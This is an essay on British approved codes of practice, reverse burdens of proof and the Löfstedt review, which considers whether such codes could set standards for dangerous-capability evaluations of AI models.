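# Approved codes of practice and comply-or-explain as standards of adequate AI safety evaluation

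## Broad safety duties and the codes that explain them

An approved code of practice gives practical guidance on how to meet duties under British workplace safety law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, approves these codes under section 16 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if a defendant on trial for breach of a safety duty departed from a relevant provision, it must satisfy the court that it met the duty in another way. Otherwise, the court will treat the breach as proved.

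This arrangement lets legislators state a duty in general terms and leave the technical detail to a document that a regulator can revise. Company law has a different rule, known as "comply or explain", under which a company either follows a code or states publicly how and why it departed from it. AI companies can use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Codes for AI companies deal partly with testing models for dangerous capabilities, a young practice in which nobody has settled how much testing is enough. Whether the British arrangement would suit such codes depends on how it works and what problem it was designed to solve.

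### The Robens Committee's case for codes

That problem was an accumulation of detailed law. In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the Secretary of State for Employment and Productivity, appointed a committee to review workplace safety under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, according to the National Archives' *Committee on Safety and Health at Work (Robens Committee)*. Work then caused around 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries a year, according to Ashton (2022) in *Reflections on Robens*. The committee reported in July 1972, and its report was still being cited abroad decades later. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, submitted the full text to a Queensland inquiry into wage theft and highlighted its most fundamental conclusion, that there are "severe practical limits" to what outside agencies can achieve through "negative regulation".

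The Robens Committee counted nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. In England, five government departments, seven inspectorates and the local authorities shared enforcement. Many of the detailed rules were out of date. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before petrochemical plants reached their modern scale, and a set from 1921 governed an abandoned method of making lead compounds. New regulations for factories, offices or shops took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen years.

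The committee's more basic objection was that most accidents did not involve a breach of any specific rule. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and could attribute only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. The inspectors thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. The committee also thought a large body of rules did some harm, because it taught people to regard safety as something inspectors impose on them.

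Regulations that prescribe an exact method go out of date, but those that state only an aim leave people unsure what to do. The committee therefore proposed putting the aims in the Act and its regulations, and the methods in separate documents that experts could revise quickly. One existing example was the law on industrial emissions, which required most of the processes it covered to use "the best practicable means" of keeping offensive gases out of the air. After discussion with industry, the chief inspector published standards that were presumed to meet this requirement. The committee recommended that, as a general rule, ministers and regulators make a new regulation only after they had explored a voluntary code or standard and found it inadequate.

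The committee admitted that the evidence was mixed. Accidents at power presses, which often ended in amputation, fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after detailed regulations came in during 1965. Ashton writes that the Trades Union Congress rejected replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, though it later joined the employers' federation in pressing ministers to legislate. Others feared that codes would be hard to enforce in the very cases that called for enforcement. The committee answered that inspectors could take a formally recognised code into account when they ordered an employer to make improvements, and that tribunals could admit it as evidence. Parliament later gave approved codes much more force than this.

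### The general duties and their limit

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 became law on 31 July 1974. Under section 1(2), a combination of regulations and approved codes would progressively replace the older statutes and "maintain or improve" the standards those statutes had set.

The central provisions are the general duties in sections 2 and 3. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This duty covers machinery and systems of work, the handling of substances, training and supervision, and the state of the workplace. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people other than its employees, such as passers-by, customers and nursing home residents, to risks to their health or safety. Breaching either duty is a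 crime. A court can fine the company and can imprison a director who consented to the offence or caused it by neglect for up to two years.

What these duties require depends almost entirely on the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Act does not define. Their usual meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, a coal miner's widow sued after part of the side of an underground roadway fell on him and killed him. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, in which the mine owner puts the risk on one side and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

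HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a precaution when the value of the harm it would avert, B, is greater than its cost, C. Under gross disproportion, the employer must take the precaution unless C is greater than kB, where k is some number above one. A guard that costs £150,000 and averts harm worth £100,000 fails the ordinary test, yet an employer would probably have to fit it. Nobody has fixed a value for k, and HSE accepts a larger k where the initial risk is larger.

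Some commentators criticise the word "gross". Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, point out that Asquith lacked the evidence to apply his own test, that *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, and that it came 25 years before the Act. They also cite *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 claim over hearing loss in knitting factories, in which Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, goes further and reads the Supreme Court majority as holding that the disproportion need not be gross. However, *Baker* concerned the Factories Act 1961, and when the Court of Appeal considered it in a criminal case later that year, it did not decide the point. HSE still applies gross disproportion, and an employer who relied on the milder test would be taking a risk.

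### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution must normally prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, so that magistrates or jurors convict only if they are sure. Safety law departs from this in places, and HSE's *Proving the offence* defines the relevant terms. The legal burden is the obligation to prove a fact in issue. A defendant who bears it need only show that the fact is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. The evidential burden is a lighter obligation to bring enough evidence for the court to consider a point, which the other side must then disprove.

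Under a presumption, a court treats a fact as proved without sufficient evidence of it. In HSE's example, someone who shows that she properly addressed and posted a letter, and that it never came back, does not have to prove that it arrived. The addressee might deny receiving it and call a neighbour who saw the postman drop a bundle of mail in the river. If the addressee has only an evidential burden, the sender must now prove delivery. If he has the legal burden, he must persuade the court that the letter probably did not arrive. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the addressee therefore wins if he has only an evidential burden but loses if he has the legal burden.

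Section 40 of the Act puts the legal burden on the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a solicitors' association's note on a House of Lords decision, prosecutors first have to prove only that the defendant did not achieve the result that section 2 or 3 requires. They do not have to identify specific failings, as long as the defendant has fair notice of the case against it.

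A jury may therefore convict a defendant while a reasonable doubt remains. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *R v Davies* (2002), where a reversing digger had crushed a subcontractor to death, but upheld the rule. The court reviewed the reasons in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a case about a nursing-home resident who died of burns from a scalding bath. People who choose to enter a regulated business accept its controls, and they know what they did and why. In the most complicated cases, only the defendant might have the relevant expertise, so the prosecution would struggle to prove what more the defendant could have done.

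The judges in *Davies* had also relied on the fact that the defendant could not go to prison. Parliament has since introduced prison sentences for these offences, but the House of Lords still approved the rule. Defence counsel in the 2021 case argued that HSE has ample powers to investigate and that both sides call experts on practicability anyway. The Court of Appeal replied mainly that the House of Lords had settled the matter, so it did not answer those two arguments in detail.

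### Four layers of rules

The general duties sit at the top of a system with three further layers, and the layers differ in the consequences of ignoring them. The Act creates the duties and the offences. Regulations, which ministers make under the Act, also bind directly, so an employer who breaks one has broken the law, whatever else it did for safety. Some regulations impose absolute requirements. Others require what is "practicable", which HSE interprets as whatever current knowledge makes possible, regardless of cost, and others require only what is reasonably practicable.

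Approved codes contain methods and standards for meeting the duties in the Act and in regulations. An employer who follows a code is doing enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers (HSE, 2024). An employer may use another method, but if it is prosecuted and the prosecution proves that it departed from the code, it has to show the court that it complied with the law in some other way (a reverse burden).

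An employer who ignores ordinary HSE guidance faces no such presumption, and the burden of proof does not shift. HSE tells employers that following the guidance is not compulsory, but that if they do follow it they will "normally" be doing enough. This is a slightly weaker assurance than the one attached to approved codes.

Guidance still matters in practice because prosecutors can use it in court to show what an employer could have foreseen or done. Inspectors also use it, together with approved codes and published technical standards, to decide what counts as good practice. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), an employer who prefers a different approach has to assure the inspector that the risks are no greater than they would be under good practice. Even complying with good practice may not be enough where a single event could harm many people.

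A code of practice with no special status can still protect employers in a civil claim, as *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) shows. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code that recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Mrs Baker worked for years at between 85 and 90 decibels and lost some of her hearing. The UK Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s and then had two more years to act. Employers who had understood the danger earlier were potentially liable from 1985. The two dissenting judges thought that anyone who read the code with the other material available by 1976, more than a decade before the majority's date for the average employer, should have seen the danger below 90 decibels.

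### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. Testers might ask a model to solve laboratory problems that arise in work with pathogens, check whether it can break into a simulated computer network, or measure how much further novices get with its help than without it. The score depends partly on the model and partly on how hard the testers try to elicit its abilities. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and computing time to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test. A model that fails a hacking task on its only attempt may well succeed if it can run code, keep notes and try a hundred times. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the testers put a lot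 of effort into elicitation, and even then a malicious user may put in more.

If a statute required developers to carry out "adequate" evaluations, two competent teams could accept that duty and still disagree about how many attempts to allow, whether to train away the model's refusals before testing it, whether to bring in outsiders, and when to test again after an update. Each further round takes time and money, and even a long run of failed attempts does not guarantee that the next will fail. Where a technology has no settled good practice, Britain's HSE advises following whatever good practice exists, then weighing each further measure against its cost. That is harder when the measure is a test meant to find out how large the risk is. HSE also would not treat the practices of the few most careful companies as the legal standard until it had evaluated and recognised them.

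A code could narrow the disagreement by specifying, for instance, a minimum number of attempts or the tools a model must have during a test. The Robens Committee said the choice between a regulation and a code should depend on whether the problem and the necessary measures can be described precisely and whether they are likely to change. In AI testing, they are hard to describe precisely and likely to change, which favours a code. For the same reasons, developers will sometimes depart from the code, some to save money and others because they have devised a better test. What legal consequences should follow when they do?

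## What happens in court when an approved code was not followed

In Britain, section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives the prosecution a presumption in its favour when an approved code was not followed. The prosecution must meet several conditions before it can use the presumption, which covers only the point that the code deals with.

### How the presumption arises

Failing to follow a code does not in itself make anyone liable in criminal or civil proceedings. Any charge against an employer must therefore be for breaching a duty in the Act or in regulations, and the prosecutor can use the code to prove the breach.

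An approved code for the duty must have existed at the time of the alleged breach. HSE can approve codes for the general duties and for most safety regulations, and each notice of approval must list the provisions the code covers. If HSE approved a code in June, the prosecution cannot use the presumption for an accident in May. It also cannot use a code on one regulation to raise a presumption about another. Approval is easy to prove, because the court accepts what appears to be HSE's notice as genuine unless someone proves otherwise.

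The court then considers relevance, applying a stricter test for the presumption than for admitting the code as evidence. A provision is admissible if the court thinks it relevant to the duty in the charge. To raise the presumption, the provision must be relevant to something the prosecution has to prove to establish the breach. For example, a provision about keeping maintenance records might be admissible because it concerns how an employer should look after a machine, but not raise the presumption because it has too little to do with whether the machine endangered anyone. In a jury trial, the judge would normally rule on relevance.

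The prosecution must also prove that the defendant failed to observe the provision at a time relevant to the charge. The Act sets no special standard of proof for this step, so presumably the usual criminal standard applies and the court must be sure.

If the prosecution succeeds, the court must treat the matter the provision relates to as proved, but that matter is usually only part of the offence. On a charge under section 3, the prosecution must prove that the defendant was an employer, that its business affected the person concerned, and that the business exposed that person to a risk. Departing from a provision on machine guards may establish the risk, but not that the defendant was an employer.

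The defendant escapes the presumption if the court is satisfied that the defendant complied with the duty on that matter in some way other than by observing the provision. The Act does not specify how strong the defendant's proof must be. HSE treats this as a legal burden, so the defendant must show that it probably complied, and raising a reasonable doubt would not be enough. The wording of section 17 supports HSE's view, because it is almost the same as Lord Steyn's description of a legal burden in *R v Lambert* (House of Lords, 2001), where he explained that a matter counts as proved unless the accused satisfies the jury of the contrary.

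HSE's guide for prosecutors cites several cases on section 40, the other reverse burden in the Act, but none on section 17, though some may exist. The best-known decisions on reverse burdens in safety law, *Davies*, *Chargot* and *AH Ltd*, leave some questions about section 17 open, and the section's wording is the main guide to the answers.

### Stronger than evidence of a breach

If a defendant departed from a code and offers no answer, section 17 requires the court to treat the breach as proved, unless something in the prosecution's own case shows that the defendant complied with the legal duty. The court has no discretion to dismiss the departure as weak evidence. Ordinary evidence is different, because a court can give it little weight and a defendant can decline to answer it in the hope that the magistrates or jurors will be left with a doubt.

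Some lawyers describe the defendant's task as harder than it is. According to Howes Percival's *Health and Safety Guidance, Codes of Practice, Approved Codes of Practice* (2022), a law firm's briefing for employers, the defendant has to prove that its measures were "every bit as effective" as following the code. Section 17 contains no such comparison. The court has to decide whether the defendant met the duty. HSE's summary, that the defendant must have complied "in some other way", is closer to the statute.

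The firm gives no source for its wording, but the idea resembles HSE's expectation that employers who do not follow good practice show that the risks are no greater than if they had. An inspector can reasonably ask for that during a visit, but a court cannot convict an employer merely because its method was somewhat less effective than the code's.

The two tests usually give the same result, because HSE approves codes as guidance on what the duty requires. They give different results when the code goes further than the duty. Suppose the method in a code costs £50,000 a year more than the employer's own method and would prevent an extra £1,000 of harm a year. The employer's method is less effective, so the employer fails the law firm's test. But the duty is only to do what is reasonably practicable, and the extra cost is fifty times the extra benefit, so a court could well find that the employer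 had met the duty.

The results also differ when a code is out of date. Employers in an industry may have learned of a hazard that the code's method misses and that a cheap device would remove. An employer that departs from the code and uses a method exactly as effective as the code's passes the test of equal effectiveness, but it has probably breached its duty by leaving the hazard in place.

Howes Percival also warn that employers will find it very difficult to depart from a code and still comply. This may be sound practical advice, because an employer that departs from the code has to be able to reconstruct, perhaps years later, what it did instead and why that was enough.

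### Two reverse burdens in one trial

Section 17 helps the prosecution with matters that it has to prove, whereas section 40 relieves it of having to prove a matter at all. Section 40 applies only to duties limited by what is practicable or reasonably practicable.

On a charge under section 2 or 3, section 17 therefore helps the prosecution less than one might expect. The prosecution must prove that the defendant exposed someone to a risk. The burden then shifts to the defendant under section 40, as Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) explains. Departure from a code can help prove the risk, but the defendant would have to prove the limits of what was practicable even without a code. On practicability, the code is ordinary evidence, though often strong, because a defendant will struggle to persuade a jury that a method was impracticable when HSE has approved it for general use.

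Section 17 matters more when the duty contains no such limit. For example, the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require employers to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from hazardous substances. Section 40 does not apply to those words, so the prosecution must prove that an assessment fell short of a rather vague standard. If a code specifies what the assessment should contain and the employer left part of it out, the court must treat the assessment as inadequate unless the employer shows otherwise.

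Although section 40 makes the prosecution's task easier, HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence during their own case of what the defendant could reasonably have done, because they may have no chance to do so later. The courts have accepted this practice, called advance rebuttal, since the 1990s. An approved code is an obvious source of such evidence.

### Why *Davies* upheld the legal burden

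Some criminal defences, such as self-defence, impose only an evidential burden, as Green and Moody (2021) point out in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*. In *R v Davies* (2002), the plant-hire operator convicted after a digger killed a subcontractor argued that section 40 should also impose only an evidential burden, because otherwise it would conflict with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights.

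The Court of Appeal held that the words "it shall be for the accused to prove" clearly created a legal burden. It then asked whether the burden was justified, necessary and proportionate. The court relied on the defendant's choice to enter a regulated business and its greater knowledge and expertise. It also relied on the prosecution still having to prove that the defendant owed the duty and had fallen short of the required safety standard, which under section 3 means that it had exposed someone to a risk.

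The judges also worried that if the defendant had a lighter burden and only needed to raise the issue, the prosecution would have to specify what the defendant should have done and defend that proposal. The trial would then be about the regulator's proposal, when Parliament had intended it to be about the defendant's conduct.

Critics reasonably reply that section 40 makes defendants disprove an element of the crime. In *AH Ltd*, the case about the scalded nursing-home resident, the Court of Appeal recorded defence counsel's point that practicability is part of the offence itself. Parliament could have created an absolute duty with a defence of having done everything practicable, but it did not. HSE accepts that practicability limits the duty and is not a separate defence. Counsel also compared workplace safety with road safety, where accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018 but prosecutors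 must still prove every element of dangerous driving.

These arguments did not succeed in *AH Ltd*, but courts do not uphold every reverse burden. In 2007, the Court of Appeal reduced one in the Official Secrets Act 1989 to an evidential burden to protect the right to a fair trial. Defendants in safety cases also have more to lose than they once did. According to Green and Moody, the average fine per conviction rose from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 by the time they wrote, and about 8% of convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody.

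The reasoning in *Davies* applies only in part to section 17. Section 17 is fairer to defendants than section 40 in one respect, because the prosecution has to prove a specific departure from a published document that the defendant could have read in advance. But the reasoning in *Davies* relied on the prosecution having to prove the risk, and section 17 can remove that requirement. The argument about expertise is also weaker when a code exists, since the prosecution can learn from it what a competent operator would have done. A defendant who challenged section 17 would therefore have arguments that *Davies* did not settle, although a court would probably be reluctant to disturb an arrangement so similar to the one the House of Lords approved.

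### A prosecution over a hotel's showers

Legionnaires' disease is a potentially fatal pneumonia that people usually catch by inhaling fine droplets of water containing legionella bacteria, which can multiply in water systems at between 20 and 45 °C. HSE's *Legionnaires' disease* (2013) contains the approved code on controlling the bacteria, and HSE still listed this edition in August 2025. The booklet prints the approved code in bold and ordinary guidance in normal type, so an employer can tell which sentences could raise the presumption. In the 2013 revision, HSE moved the technical guidance into a separate publication and gave approved status to text on risk assessment, among other subjects. The bold paragraphs on risk assessment cover what managers have to do and contain no technical settings.

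Paragraph 32, which is in bold, requires whoever is responsible for a water system to review the risk assessment regularly and whenever there is reason to believe it may no longer be valid. Suppose a hotel assessed its system when every room was in use. It then closes the top floor for the winter, leaving water standing in the pipes, and reopens it in spring without reviewing the assessment. A guest on that floor falls ill with Legionnaires' disease, and prosecutors charge the hotel under section 3 with exposing its guests to a risk. They do not have to prove that the guest caught the disease from the shower, because exposure to the risk is enough.

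The code covers section 3, and HSE approved it long before the events. The hotel might argue that paragraph 32 is about paperwork, not whether the water was dangerous. The judge would probably disagree, since reviews are meant to find new dangers and closing a floor is a clear reason for one. The prosecution uses the booking records and the date on the old assessment to prove that the hotel did not follow the paragraph. The jury must then treat the guests' exposure to a risk as proved unless the hotel satisfies them that it complied with section 3 in another way.

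In one version of the trial, automatic valves had flushed every shower daily throughout the winter. Sensors had recorded water temperatures, which stayed outside the range in which the bacteria multiply. A laboratory had tested samples from every room before the floor reopened and found no legionella. The engineer who runs the system explains this to the jury, which concludes that the hotel probably did not expose its guests to any real risk and acquits it. The hotel had to show only that it had met its duty to the guests, not that flushing and testing were as good as a review.

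In another version, a caretaker remembers running the showers "most weeks" but kept no log. The hotel has one clean sample from one room. Its expert thinks the water was probably safe, while the prosecution's expert replies that bacteria can grow unnoticed in rarely used pipes. The jurors find the two equally persuasive. Because the hotel has not shown that it probably complied, the risk is taken as proved. The hotel can still try to prove under section 40 that it could not reasonably have done more, but the jury convicts because a review would have cost little compared with the danger of a fatal infection.

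The burden of proof decides cases like the second. If section 17 had imposed only an evidential burden, the caretaker's account and the clean sample would probably have been enough to make the prosecution prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt. The table shows how the jury would decide the issue under each burden, assuming the hotel has produced enough evidence to raise it.

| The jury's view of whether the hotel complied | Evidential burden | Legal burden |
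|---|---|---|
| It probably did | Hotel wins | Hotel wins |
| The evidence is evenly balanced | Hotel wins | Prosecution wins |
| It probably did not, but there is a reasonable doubt | Hotel wins | Prosecution wins |
| It certainly did not | Prosecution wins | Prosecution wins |

Even the well-run hotel could be convicted on a different charge. The regulations on hazardous substances themselves require employers to review their risk assessments regularly. If the prosecution charged the hotel with failing to do that, evidence of flushing and sampling would help only if it amounted to a review. A defendant has much more freedom to use another method when the underlying duty is to achieve a result, such as keeping guests safe, than when it is to carry out a particular procedure.

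### Defendants who followed the code

HSE tells employers that if they follow an approved code, they "will be doing enough" on the specific matters it covers. Under sections 16 and 17 of the Act, failing to follow a code can establish part of the prosecution's case, but neither section requires a court to treat following the code as meeting the duty. An approved code therefore does not provide what is usually called a safe harbour.

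Following the code still helps a defendant a great deal. Section 17 makes relevant provisions of the code admissible and doesn't limit this to the prosecution, so a defendant can use them to show that it did everything reasonably practicable. HSE would also find it awkward to prosecute an employer for doing what HSE had said was enough. But local authorities enforce safety law in some workplaces, and whoever prosecutes, the court decides for itself what the duty requires. HSE accepts in its legionella booklet, in a passage about who counts as an employee, that only the courts can interpret the law authoritatively.

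HSE's promise is also limited to the matters on which the code gives advice. If a hotel followed every approved paragraph on risk assessment, identified a contaminated tank and then did nothing about it, its assessment might be beyond criticism, but it would have no defence for failing to control the risk. The position is less clear when an employer follows a code that covers the matter but knows something that HSE did not know when it approved the code. In the civil case of *Baker*, employers who had understood the danger of noise earlier than others could not rely on the official limit for as long. A criminal court might take a similar view of an employer that knew the code was inadequate for its own site.

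According to HSE, a court sentencing a convicted defendant can take into account how far the defendant fell short of the proper standard. If both are convicted, an employer that followed most of a code but departed from one provision is therefore likely to receive a lighter sentence than one that ignored the code.

### Inspectors' notices

Inspectors can act without a trial. An improvement notice gives an employer a deadline for correcting a breach, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that involves a risk of serious injury. Either notice can refer to an approved code to set out what the employer should do. The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, where the section 17 presumption does not apply because it covers only criminal proceedings. Disobeying a notice is a separate offence, which the prosecution can prove without relying on the code.

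HSE's inspectors can issue a notice of contravention only if they are satisfied that reasonably practicable measures were missing. In *AH Ltd*, counsel for the director relied on these notices to challenge the reverse burden. The Court of Appeal thought the notices had little relevance, because the authorities can prosecute without issuing one.

### Civil claims and the RR10 study

A person who sues an employer for compensation cannot use the section 17 presumption either. The claimant must prove the case on the balance of probabilities and can offer the code as evidence of what a reasonable employer would have done. Until 2013, injured workers could often sue directly for breach of a safety regulation, in some cases without proving that the employer had been careless. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 removed that right for most regulations. Claimants now commonly rely on negligence,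 and according to the legal information service Lexis+, statutory duties and guidance help define the standard of care.

A textbook from 2000 explained that a regulation can matter in a negligence claim even when nobody can sue for breach of it. The general regulations on managing safety excluded civil claims at that time, but the textbook argued that a missing risk assessment could still be important evidence that an employer had been careless. Pearce (2014), in *An exploration of the social factors that may have contributed*, quotes this argument in a study of how courts interpret safety guidance and regulations, which HSE commissioned and published in 2002 as research report RR10.

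Pearce, an ergonomist, studied claims for injuries to the hands, arms, shoulders and neck that workers blamed on their jobs, and had appeared as an expert witness in such cases. No central archive of the judgments existed, so Pearce set up a website to collect case reports and asked lawyers, insurers and other experts for more. The main analysis covered 104 judgments from between January 1993 and June 2001, in 97 cases involving 125 claimants. Most of the cases were in the County Courts, while seven went to the Court of Appeal and one of those reached the House of Lords.

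Every case was a civil claim, so none could test the section 17 presumption. Pearce warned that the sample might not be representative and refused to calculate how often claimants won. Judgments came about six years after the injury on average, so relatively few dealt with the safety regulations that came into force in 1993. In its summary of the report, HSE nevertheless thought that civil courts had probably examined some of these regulations more often and in more depth than criminal courts had.

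The judges mostly used HSE's guidance to decide whether an employer could have foreseen the injury, and their readings of it varied considerably. They also disagreed about the regulations. One County Court judge held that the manual handling rules were not aimed at a man who packed about 3,000 bags of crisps an hour. Another decided that the same rules required a detailed risk assessment for a job handling light objects. A third read the regulations on computer screens as entitling a manager to a ten-minute break every hour. Pearce thought an ordinary reader of HSE's guidance might not have expected that.

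Sometimes the courts demanded less of employers than HSE did. HSE's guidance on computer work urged employers to encourage staff to report symptoms early. In *Pickford v Imperial Chemical Industries*, a secretary with cramp in her hand argued that her employer should have warned her about the condition. The House of Lords rejected her claim in 1998, and Lord Hope reasoned that a warning about such a poorly understood disorder might help to bring it on. The comparison is imperfect, because she fell ill before the computer regulations came into force and because warning staff about a specific condition differs from encouraging them to report symptoms.

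Pearce concluded that following HSE's guidance might be more than the law required in some circumstances and not enough in others. This was partly because regulatory duties differ from the law of negligence, a difference the guidance did not always address. Pearce suggested that if court decisions seemed inconsistent with the guidance, HSE might need to revise it, either to match the decisions or to make its meaning clearer to judges.

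## How a code is approved, revised and withdrawn

A paragraph in an approved code can shift the burden of proof in a criminal trial, so it matters who writes it and who can block it. HSE makes most of the decisions, but it cannot approve, revise or withdraw a code unless a minister agrees.

### The steps in section 16

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE may write a code itself, issue one prepared by somebody else, or approve one that another organisation publishes. In each case, HSE has to consider the code suitable for giving practical guidance on the general duties or on safety regulations. It can approve part of an outside organisation's code. If a trade association published forty pages on cranes, HSE could approve only the ten on inspection, and the other thirty would have no special status in court.

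Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and any others that the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, tells it to consult. It must then obtain the Secretary of State's consent. After approving the code, it issues a notice identifying the code, the date approval takes effect and the duties covered. Ministers lay safety regulations before Parliament, but section 16 gives Parliament no vote on a code.

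HSE must follow the same steps to approve a revision, however small. To withdraw approval, it must again consult and obtain consent, then issue a notice stating the date approval ends. Section 16 sets no timetable for reviewing codes, so an old code keeps its legal effect until HSE revises it or withdraws approval.

Approval covers a particular text. If the trade association rewrote its ten pages a year later, the new version would have no special effect until HSE had consulted on it, obtained consent and approved it. Otherwise a private body could change what a defendant has to prove in a criminal trial. The Act does, however, allow regulations to refer to an outside document "as revised or re-issued from time to time".

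### Checks on a regulator that also prosecutes

HSE both writes codes and brings prosecutions under the Act, so it may later rely on its own code against a defendant. The main check is that a minister who answers to Parliament must consent to the code. Consultation is a weaker check, because HSE chooses most of the bodies it consults and does not have to follow their advice. Section 16 does not specifically mention employers or trade unions, although in practice HSE has held public consultations.

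The notice protects defendants by fixing which text applied on which date, but mistakes can still happen. In October 2014, HSE published an edition of its booklet on consulting workers that wrongly labelled three paragraphs as approved code, and it corrected the online version on 27 February 2015. Because a court treats text that appears to be approved as approved unless someone proves otherwise, an employer prosecuted over one of those paragraphs during those four months might have had to prove that the booklet was wrong.

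### The Löfstedt review

In March 2011 the government asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor who studies risk, to look for ways to reduce the burden of safety law on business without making workplaces more dangerous. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2011) found no case for radical change to the law. Most people who gave evidence saw approved codes as a vital link between broad duties and everyday practice, but some codes were out of date, and some were too long and technical for small firms. Readers could also struggle to tell which parts of a booklet were regulations, approved code or ordinary guidance. According to Mondaq's *Approved Codes Of Practice*, Löfstedt told a briefing in January 2012 that he didn't understand it himself.

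A government review in 1994 had already found that people did not generally understand the limited role of approved codes, and had promised to re-examine them. Löfstedt recommended that HSE review all its codes, 53 by the report's count, and finish the first phase by June 2012. HSE was to check whether each code was still needed, up to date and suited to its readers, and whether it stated unambiguously what the law required.

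Health and Safety Bulletin, a trade journal that followed the review through 2013, put the total at 52 codes. HSE consulted on 30 of them between July and September 2012. It proposed to make major changes to 12, make minor changes to 14, leave one unchanged and withdraw three. It left another 20 to separate reviews of the law on subjects such as mining and construction, and was already dealing with the remaining two.

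By March 2014, HSE had finished reviewing 19 codes, according to a minister's answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Stephen Timms* (2014). It had revised five, merged nine into three and withdrawn five, leaving eight codes in place of the 19. It expected to review 14 more by the end of that year and the last 19 as the legislation behind them changed. The construction code was among those left until later. HSE had proposed withdrawing it, and lists its booklet on the 2015 construction regulations as guidance only.

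HSE withdrew codes for different reasons. It thought the code on preventing accidents to children in agriculture added little to already specific regulations, though it worried that withdrawal might send the industry a "dangerous (negative) message". It withdrew the code on gas service pipes because some of its provisions went further than the regulations. Such a code can be unfair to a defendant, who might have to prove compliance after omitting a step the law never required.

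### Why L21 went

The most disputed withdrawal was of L21, the general code on managing health and safety. It accompanied regulations that require every employer to assess risks, so it concerned far more businesses than a code on quarries or diving. Löfstedt had written that L21 would "particularly benefit from a comprehensive review" with small firms in mind. Some people who gave evidence wanted it to emphasise more strongly that employers need to record only the significant findings of a risk assessment.

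HSE proposed to withdraw the code instead. Of the 214 people and organisations that expressed a view, 48% agreed and 52% did not, and Health and Safety Bulletin reported that most of the important representative bodies were opposed. In December 2012, HSE's board delayed its decision to see a new version of HSE's main guidance on safety management first. It approved the withdrawal on 30 January 2013, and the code lapsed at the end of July. A professional body for safety practitioners started a petition to save the code, which by October had 9,407 of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

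HSE argued that its other guidance already covered everything in L21, and that an approved code was not the best way to explain these regulations. HSE may well have been right that employers could find the same advice elsewhere, but ordinary guidance does not have the same legal effect as an approved code. The regulations require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, the sort of vague standard for which prosecutors most need a code. After HSE withdrew L21, prosecutors could no longer prove that an assessment fell short of this standard by showing that the employer had left out something the code called for. Employers also lost the firmer assurance that an approved code gives them.

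*Reclaiming health and safety for all* (Löfstedt, 2013), a progress report published a few days before the board's decision, did not oppose the withdrawal but warned that people might wrongly take the removal of a code to mean that the legal duty had been weakened or removed.

### The injury lawyers' objections

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), most of whose members act for injured claimants, supported the review in principle. In *Consultation on proposals to review HSE's Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs)* (2012), it argued that the codes were valuable because an employer who followed one could be certain of complying with the law. HSE made much the same point in its consultation paper. APIL said it could not judge the new codes without seeing drafts, and it opposed a plan to cap the length of each code. HSE later dropped the cap and consulted on drafts of several codes.

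The drafts caused a more serious disagreement. In 2013, HSE published a new version of L24, the code on workplace conditions such as cleanliness, ventilation and temperature. HSE said it had simplified the language and changed no duties, apart from some listed updates to the legislation. APIL compared the old and new texts line by line in *Consultation on proposed new draft Approved Code of Practice for the Workplace* (2013) and concluded that several duties had changed.

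The old code called for floors to be cleaned at least weekly and for loose dirt and refuse in factories to be removed at least daily. The draft said only that workplaces should be "regularly cleaned", which APIL thought an employer might take to mean twice a year. The draft also appeared to confine the advice on maintenance to equipment that could put workers at "serious risk", a limit that is not in the regulation. It dropped a reminder that employers must assess risks, and HSE withdrew L21, the code devoted to that subject, in the same month that APIL complained about the omission.

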